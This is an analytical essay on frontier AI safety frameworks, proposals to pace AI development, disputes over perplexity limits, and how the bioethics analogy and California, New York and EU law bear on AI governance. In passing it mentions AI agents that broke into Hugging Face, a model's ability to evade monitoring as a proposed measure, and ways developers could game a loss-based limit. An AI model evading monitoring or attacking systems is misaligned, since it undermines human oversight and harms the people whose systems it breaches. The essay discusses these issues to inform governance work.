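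The same finding would have tested Anthropic much harder under the policy it had until February. According to GovAI, that policy used a doubling as the measure for the higher of its two thresholds for AI research, and even at the lower one Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Without adequate safeguards, it would have had to pause or publicly rely on the policy's exception. The projects in the new plan cost money too, but a company in Anthropic's position would want many of them anyway, such as better protection against theft, so carrying them out will be weaker evidence of restraint than a pause would have been.

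Anthropic might still have to delay work because of its commitments about competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained. If its rivals are close and careful, it must be as careful as they are. If they are close and at least one is careless, it has no such duty. Anthropic itself decides which of these situations it is in. Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research, which does not suggest that it is confident of its lead.

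Whether the company or a model has crossed the threshold also affects the outside review. The plan for this threshold includes Risk Reports with external review, but the detailed rule requiring a full review applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*. If Anthropic's next report covers only models like Mythos 5.2, the company could argue that this rule does not yet apply, even though it has told investors that it has met the threshold.

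## Agreement on pacing AI development and disagreement on its terms

A frontier safety framework governs one company's models. In 2026, people across the industry endorsed the broader principle that AI development as a whole should go no faster than safety allows. They usually call this pacing.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a more capable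 group with similar faults might do enormous damage.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and xAI founder Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) than give up human control of the future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

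These endorsements are stronger evidence of agreement than a signature under "fairness", because competitors are publicly asking for something that would slow their own products. But a company gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down as long as none has to.

### What each party would require

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco on pacing AI development, an idea that nobody knew how to put into practice. Leicht sorted the possible methods into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI. Safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard, and speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

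Anthropic and OpenAI have specified the principle differently. The table separates the law Amodei wants from what Anthropic is doing voluntarily.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own trial | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a slowdown | A company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | A developer reaches an agreed limit |
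| How to measure progress | By the model's capabilities | By the model's capabilities | By perplexity and other measurements |
| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | Until people can understand and monitor AI well enough |
| Who enforces it | A government agency, which could lengthen the wait | Anthropic | Not specified |
| Whether the party acts alone | No, the law would bind its rivals too | Yes | It asks every developer to make the commitment |

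*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a waiting period, and a more general power to pace development. During the waiting period, a company could not use its new model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei would let the government block training or release if the risk was unacceptable, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

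Rules that follow from the same principle can require different waits. Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1, using the same pretrained model as before but much better reinforcement learning, which makes the new version far more capable. Under Amodei's law, the company could not use it to improve future models until at least April 30, or May 30 if the wait were 90 days. Under the rule Anthropic is trying out, it could start on March 15. A limit based on perplexity alone would impose no wait, because perplexity measures only the pretrained model, which has not changed.

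OpenAI and Amodei also have somewhat different reasons for wanting to slow down. Amodei wants time to improve alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. If a company could prove that its model was aligned, Amodei's main reason for delay would disappear, but Altman and Brockman's concern would remain.

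### The argument over perplexity

Eight days before Altman and Brockman made their proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

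perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

If a model always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model that always gave it 1/4 would have a lower perplexity of 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which falls from about 2.08 to 1.39 in this example.

Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large collection of text, and that other techniques mostly harness the resulting intelligence. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss, the predictor's error, has remained a good measure of progress while many standard tests have become obsolete. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached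 a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's measurements, although they helped competitors see where the company stood.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), describes the drawbacks.

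The first is that loss does not measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In an invented example, a developer could blend the predictions of a model whose perplexity is 4 with 20% random noise. The probability of the correct next piece would fall by about a fifth, so perplexity would rise to about 5. The developer could remove the noise later. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces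 the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

An auditor would catch that trick easily. It would be harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several pieces of text at once, because it could have good reasons for the change even if it worsened the models' perplexity. Larsen and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what counts as gaming the measure.

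The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also keep looking for better training methods while a limit was in force, then use all the improvements at once when somebody lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues think this problem affects almost every way of slowing AI. They still support a perplexity limit as a first step if a reasonable third party applies it, though Pachocki did not name such a party.

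#### How far apart the two companies are

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining. He also wanted to base the limits on "other measurements", which could include the three Kaplan wants to add: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the chief scientists agree on the proposal's main weakness and disagree mostly about how central perplexity should be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

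Kaplan's extra measures could be harder to agree on. Anthropic and OpenAI already define a dangerous acceleration of AI research very differently, and Anthropic has struggled to apply its own definition. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures could inform the public, but somebody would still have to decide which value should trigger a slowdown.

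Neither company has proposed a numerical limit at which to stop. Choosing a limit could reopen much of the disagreement, because the same limit will restrict some companies years before others.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Amodei's November essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision, and the delay did not affect models that customers were already using. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

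Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose customers by starting late, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when training begins.

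Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also modelled the waiting periods. His estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
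| Wait of 14 days, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait, which it describes as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, waiting fourteen days for each would delay it by 84 days. This estimate is deliberately generous, since it assumes no progress during the waits. Häggström reads Amodei as unwilling to adopt the longer period unless rivals do the same, which fits the reasoning Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause.

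The delay, like OpenAI's pauses earlier in the autumn, is some evidence of agreement in conduct, but it is hard to know how much. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose job includes checking that it keeps its commitments, so outsiders may eventually have better evidence. For now, Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met the standard it set for resuming.

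### Who would have the power to say no

A waiting period or a limit needs somebody to enforce it, and the companies' proposals on enforcement differ widely. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a Tech Policy Press analysis, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies. They judged the most consequential disagreement to be whether to slow or stop frontier development at all.

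| Company | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test frontier models and block a release that risks catastrophe |
| OpenAI | A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing US testing body, with no position on whether it could stop a release |
| Google | A new body, funded by industry and supervised by government, to which developers certify their own models before a much more capable release |
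| Microsoft | A regulator that licenses models for deployment and data centres for training |
| Meta | No review before release, but companies would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training |

The comparison appeared on November 2, before OpenAI proposed shared limits. Its entry for Microsoft comes from a 2023 document that predates the debate over pacing. The comparison is still a useful check on the endorsements. Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Google's plan would give the government no general power to block a model. Altman also backed the call, but OpenAI's policy agenda left open whether the government should have that power.

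Suppose an agency tested a new model and thought it too dangerous to release, but its developer disagreed. Anthropic's plan would let the agency keep the model off the market. Google's would let the developer release the model once the developer had certified that it met the requirements. Meta's would give the government a good deal of information about the model but no review at which to stop its release.

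### Those who reject pacing or distrust it

Meta objects that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. If that is right, waiting 60 to 90 days would be reckless, whatever the benefit to safety. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building the most powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for caution. They disagree partly about a fact, the size of the lead, and partly about how much danger is worth accepting to preserve it.

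David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the motive behind Amodei's November plan. According to the Axios report, he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Pielemeier and colleagues also cite Cohere among the competitors that pushed back against the calls for regulation. In its response, Cohere asks who gets to define the rules for AI, a reasonable question from a smaller developer when the largest ones are proposing those rules.

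The charge has some force, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a company roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they weigh more heavily on small firms. But a limit at the frontier has the opposite effect, because it stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for something else. Mixed motives are still quite possible, and the rules could be good or bad whatever the motives.

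Sacks is less opposed to slowing research on recursive self-improvement than the charge suggests. Leicht notes that Sacks has been sceptical of recursive self-improvement and would rather see companies spend computing power on products. In practice, that would limit the computing power going into the research, so someone can reject the case for pacing and still favour one of its methods.

Other critics accept the principle but think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Häggström thinks safety allows no further progress towards self-improving AI, so a company should stop at once, even if its rivals don't. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very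 small, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei believes good choices can make the risk very small, and he rarely mentions international agreement. "No faster than safety allows" can therefore mean a two-week wait or a complete stop, depending on how dangerous someone thinks the next model is.

### A shared aim or the start of a shared rule

On one reading, this repeats what happened with the principles of bioethics. The parties adopted a phrase broad enough for all of them to accept, then disagreed about when it applies, how to measure it and who decides. Employees, executives and their critics can all support pacing because nobody has said exactly what it forbids.

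On the other reading, such detailed disagreement is an early stage of agreeing on a rule. The fairness principles in AI documents came with no common measure to argue about. In the debate over pacing, Pachocki and Kaplan, the chief scientists of two rival companies, published data they would normally keep secret, named specific faults in one measure, and partly agreed on how to fix it, all within two weeks. They are working towards the shared way of assessing evidence that Rawls thought people needed.

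So far, the evidence favours the first reading. No two developers have adopted the same limit or waiting period, and developers have not agreed on who would enforce one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their loss curves, but doing so does not yet restrain either company. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses were real sacrifices, but each company was following its own standard.

This judgment could change quickly, because the most specific proposals were only days old in early December 2026. The evidence would be much stronger if two companies accepted the same number, measured on the same texts by the same auditor. It would be stronger still if one of them reached that number and stopped while a competitor was close behind.

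## Whether bioethics is a fair comparison

In bioethics, shared words eventually led to some shared rules, and the same could happen with pacing if AI has whatever turned words into rules in medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that it does not. He accepted that principles had greatly influenced medical ethics, but credited four things that AI development lacked: a common aim backed by duties to the patient, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Without these, he thought, agreement on principles would hide deep disagreements and might do little to change what developers do.

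Mittelstadt wrote about AI of every kind, including systems used in insurance and criminal sentencing, four years before the first frontier safety framework. Some of his premises are more accurate today than others.

### A common aim

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, though they may disagree about how. Professional codes and the law also give the doctor a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, so two doctors who disagree about what beneficence requires must both argue in terms of the patient's good. Mittelstadt thought this made ethical decisions in medicine cooperative. He expected them to be competitive in AI, because developers, customers and the people affected often want different things, and a company's main duties are to its shareholders.

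This is still true. No law in California, New York or the European Union gives frontier developers a fiduciary duty to the public. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to represent wider interests, but its founders may be able to overrule it. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the patient. If a criminal uses a model to help start an epidemic, the people who die may never have used the model or heard of its developer.

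The contrast is weaker for medical research than for ordinary care. A researcher wants knowledge that will help future patients, a participant may want treatment, and a drug company wants a product it can sell. The disputes over placebos and premature babies arose from conflicts like these, so research on people resembles AI development more than ordinary care does. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps hospitals and drug companies from sacrificing patients to profit. This is fair, but it relies on accountability rather than a common aim.

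Frontier developers share the narrow aim of avoiding a catastrophe, because none of them would benefit from one. But a company that keeps the profit from a risky release and bears only a small part of the possible harm will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

### Professional history

Medicine's codes go back to the Hippocratic Oath, and doctors have often rewritten them after disasters. Mittelstadt notes that the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to do good for patients, and that respect for patients' autonomy grew later. AI had not gone through a comparable turning point. Its developers came from many disciplines and might never learn whom their decisions had harmed.

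The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may prove to be such a turning point. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused some of its training, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and California's governor had ordered officials to recommend stronger laws. Congress took about two years to respond to the exposure of the Tuskegee study, but its response led to rules that researchers still follow. It is too early to know whether anything written in the autumn of 2026 will last as long.

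A long history can also preserve bad norms. Percival's belief that doctors could withhold the truth from patients survived well into the twentieth century. The principles that American research ethics eventually adopted came from a commission that included lawyers and theologians and took about four years. A young field could set up a similar commission without waiting for its traditions to develop.

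Mittelstadt's point about the variety of AI work also applies less to frontier developers. It is hard to write one professional norm for everybody who builds hiring software, medical scanners and chatbots, but it should be easier for a dozen companies that train similar models and worry about many of the same dangers.

### Methods for applying principles

Doctors rarely cite principles when treating a patient. According to Mittelstadt, they rely on hospital policies and precedents that already take the principles into account, and ethics committees, professional societies and licensing bodies handle difficult cases. AI developers had no proven equivalent. He added that agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it, so each step from principle to practice needs its own defence. For example, two companies' agreement that hiring software should be fair does not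 justify either company's way of testing it.

Frontier safety frameworks are a method of this kind, but they are unproven. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons gave ambiguous results. OpenAI upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades failed within weeks.

"Proven" also overstates the evidence for medicine's methods. Chairs of research ethics committees split almost evenly on whether electromyography was too risky for healthy children. Most of the committee studies described earlier measured how long reviews took or how much decisions varied, not how much harm the committees prevented. The advantage of medicine's methods is that people have studied their faults for decades and corrected some, as the US government did when it required a single committee to review most studies conducted at several sites.

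### Accountability

A doctor who harms a patient through negligence may have to pay damages, and a licensing board can end the doctor's career. Under the Common Rule, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts.

In 2019 there was little like this for AI. Most countries let anyone work as a software engineer without a licence, and professional bodies such as the IEEE could expel members but not stop them from working. Mittelstadt cited a review of many studies which found that a code of ethics has no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation makes it part of its culture and actively enforces it.

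If that finding is right, his argument depends heavily on enforcement, which is also what has changed most since he wrote.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

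The law defines catastrophic risk but lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two companies each have a model that makes a novice three times as likely to succeed in growing a dangerous virus. One company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model doubles the novice's chances, and the other's requires them only once a model multiplies those chances by five. If both release their models without those safeguards, only the first company breaks the law.

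A company can also change the promise. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. Even if that commitment had been in the framework the law requires, Anthropic could have lawfully removed it by explaining why.

The law may not cover the companies' voluntary policies, since Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with it. California could argue that it does, because the law defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

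Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

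Employees are a less reliable source than they might be because California's new whistleblower protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside that group can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of the law, but may have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

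Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, view the same design more favourably. They argue that companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check what they say. Because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work, they think the law should also produce evidence for better ones. After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

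Singer and colleagues list several choices that California still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be. If the state accepts a framework in which a company promises only to set thresholds "using expert judgment", the company could follow it while doing almost anything. Requiring measurable thresholds would let the attorney general check the company's conduct against them and let everyone else compare them across companies.

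The disagreement with ARI is smaller than it looks, because the trust is already in place but much of the verification is still to come. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, and they write that the law should not be the final step.

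#### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office that can write further rules. The office could demand more information about thresholds, but the law does not clearly give it the power to set them. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because New York revised its law to match California's, the similarity is weak evidence that the states reached the same view independently.

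The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do so, but states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that signs the code must set tiers of risk for four named dangers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's safety rules. Each danger must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin and may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable.

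OpenAI's legal framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers. That is hard to reconcile with the code, unless OpenAI has given regulators more detail than it has published.

Each developer still chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, but it must justify the decision to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, and give the office an unredacted copy of its framework. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to obtain access to models, require changes and impose fines, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request source code. For now, the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. It reports that most of the relevant developers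 have signed the code.

| | What the law or code fixes | What the developer decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A duty to publish and follow a framework, and a definition of catastrophic risk | Thresholds, safeguards and the extent of outside testing | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same duty and definition, with faster incident reports | The same matters | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
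| European Union | Four dangers to cover, measurable tiers, a safety margin, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where to set the tiers and what is acceptable, though the AI Office can intervene | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these laws sets a capability threshold. The European approach is most likely to produce a shared one, because the AI Office sees several companies' justifications and can press companies whose justifications are weak. If it applied the same standard to everyone, it could become the kind of interpreter the National Commission wanted when it wrote the Belmont Report, but never got. It would need enough experts to do so, and the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety rules backed a proposal to expand the European Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

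California may go further too. On November 18, state officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for every AI company, require independent testing, and gain the power to shut down dangerous models and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has already passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

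AEI defends the current approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write a particular test score into a statute, but a weaker objection to letting a regulator set standards and update them.

#### Medicine's own record

Accountability in medicine has often failed. The US Public Health Service began requiring committee review of the research it funded in 1966, yet its own study at Tuskegee continued until 1972. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined about 30,000 patient records from 1984 at New York hospitals, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. After the oxygen trial, OHRP suspended its action against the university and never finished the guidance it had promised.

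The Common Rule also leaves local committees to judge how much risk is reasonable, so AI laws that leave developers to set thresholds are less unusual than critics suggest.

The important difference between research ethics and AI development is who decides whether work goes ahead. A research ethics committee often belongs to the institution that wants to do the study, but the researcher cannot approve the study alone, and every committee applies the same published regulations. A frontier developer writes the standard, applies it to its own model and decides whether to go ahead. Mittelstadt's premise about accountability is therefore only partly out of date, because developers now have legal reasons to keep their promises but are under much less legal pressure to make good ones.

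### Competitors, revisions and rare events

The comparison has other weaknesses that matter more for frontier developers than for the wider field Mittelstadt described.

A handful of directly competing AI developers write the most influential frameworks. This could make agreement easier than in bioethics, since a few chief executives can meet more easily than thousands of research ethics committees. But it also makes agreement more fragile, because the frameworks' competitor clauses can let developers relax their commitments when a rival is careless. Hospitals have no similar reason to drop informed consent when another hospital is careless.

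Developers can also rewrite their own rules quickly. The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration of Helsinki about every seven or eight years, after long consultations. Anthropic has published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy about every four months. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it gives people less time to learn what a rule means by applying it to many cases.

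Finally, frameworks are meant to prevent events that have rarely or never happened. The researchers who ran the oxygen trial could count deaths among about 1,300 babies, but nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way. Suppose ten companies have each gone three years without one. That record would be about 97% likely if each company had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and about 74% likely if the chance were 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally probable should end up only about 57% confident in the lower one, even though they differ tenfold.

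Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in provide more evidence, but people can interpret them differently. Developers will therefore find it harder than doctors to settle their factual disagreements, and those who choose different thresholds don't necessarily have different values.

### Stating the tensions

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) also started from bioethics in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. While Mittelstadt asked whether AI had the institutions that made principles effective in medicine, they pointed out that even the strongest supporters of principlism think principles are not enough on their own. They also asked whether the similar lists in AI showed a deep consensus or only that the writers had read the same papers.

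They advised stating the conflicts between principles openly. They used "tension" for any case in which people seem to have to give up some of one value to get more of another. Their main example was a British parliamentary committee's view that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Suppose one system diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly but cannot explain itself, while another explains every diagnosis but gets only 900 right (these numbers are invented). Someone applying the committee's principle would reject the first system without having to consider the 50 extra mistakes. Once somebody states the tension, patients and doctors can discuss how much an explanation is worth, and engineers can try to build a system that is both accurate and explainable.

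Whittlestone and colleagues distinguished unavoidable tensions from those that exist only because of current technology or institutions. Frontier developers face a conflict between caution and staying at the frontier, and it depends on what their rivals do. Anthropic, for example, thinks a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe. A law binding every developer could remove most of this conflict, but better engineering at Anthropic alone could not.

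The long argument over placebos shows that stating a tension does not resolve it. But that argument has at least narrowed the disagreement, whereas people who say only that research should be ethical would not know where they disagree.

### The defence of shared principles

Shared principles can be useful even without shared rules because they give people a common language, which Mittelstadt himself counts among principlism's achievements. In the dispute over the HIV trials, the heads of two US agencies used the Belmont principles to explain which parts of their critics' argument they accepted and which they rejected.

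Principles also give outsiders some basis for criticism, though specific commitments give them a better one. Whittlestone and colleagues cite companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. These promises are clear enough to hold people to, but they apply to only one sector and have many opponents.

The best evidence for the defence is that principles can become the basis for law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles based on "trust but verify" in June, and California had a law by the end of September. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis that the bill was meant to carry out the report's recommendations. The legislature also noted that leading developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. In this case lawmakers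 built on companies' declarations, which Mittelstadt had feared would give governments a reason not to regulate.

But the law is limited to what developers already shared. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The version that passed requires a framework, which most leading developers already had, and leaves open the thresholds on which they differ. CSIS found a similar pattern among governments, which agree on the broad outline of AI regulation but disagree about definitions and scope. A first draft helps turn an existing agreement into law, but it doesn't resolve the remaining disagreements.

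### Which inferences survive

The most important lesson of bioethics is that people can agree on principles for decades and still disagree about the rules that follow from them. The differences Mittelstadt identifies between medicine and AI development strengthen this lesson. Medicine had duties to patients, long-established codes, ethics committees and courts, yet people in the field still disagreed about placebos and acceptable risk to children. AI developers with fewer of these advantages have even less reason to expect that a shared list of principles will lead them to the same rules.

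It also seems safe to expect agreement on procedures to come first, since frontier safety frameworks and the new laws both fit that pattern.

Bioethics gives much weaker grounds for hoping that AI developers will gradually agree on rules, as doctors and researchers agreed on consent. Rules on consent spread with the help of governments, funders and journals that could refuse to approve, pay for or publish a study. Regulators have only begun to acquire similar powers over AI, and none has yet used them to set a common threshold. If the AI Office or California does so, developers may quickly follow the same rule, but their compliance with a regulator's rule would not show that they had already agreed on it.

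Bioethics is a poor guide to how long this will take in AI. It took about half a century for consent to reach a detailed international standard, while California made frameworks compulsory about two years after the first one appeared. A law can spread a procedure that quickly, but nobody can speed up the collection of evidence about disasters that have not happened.
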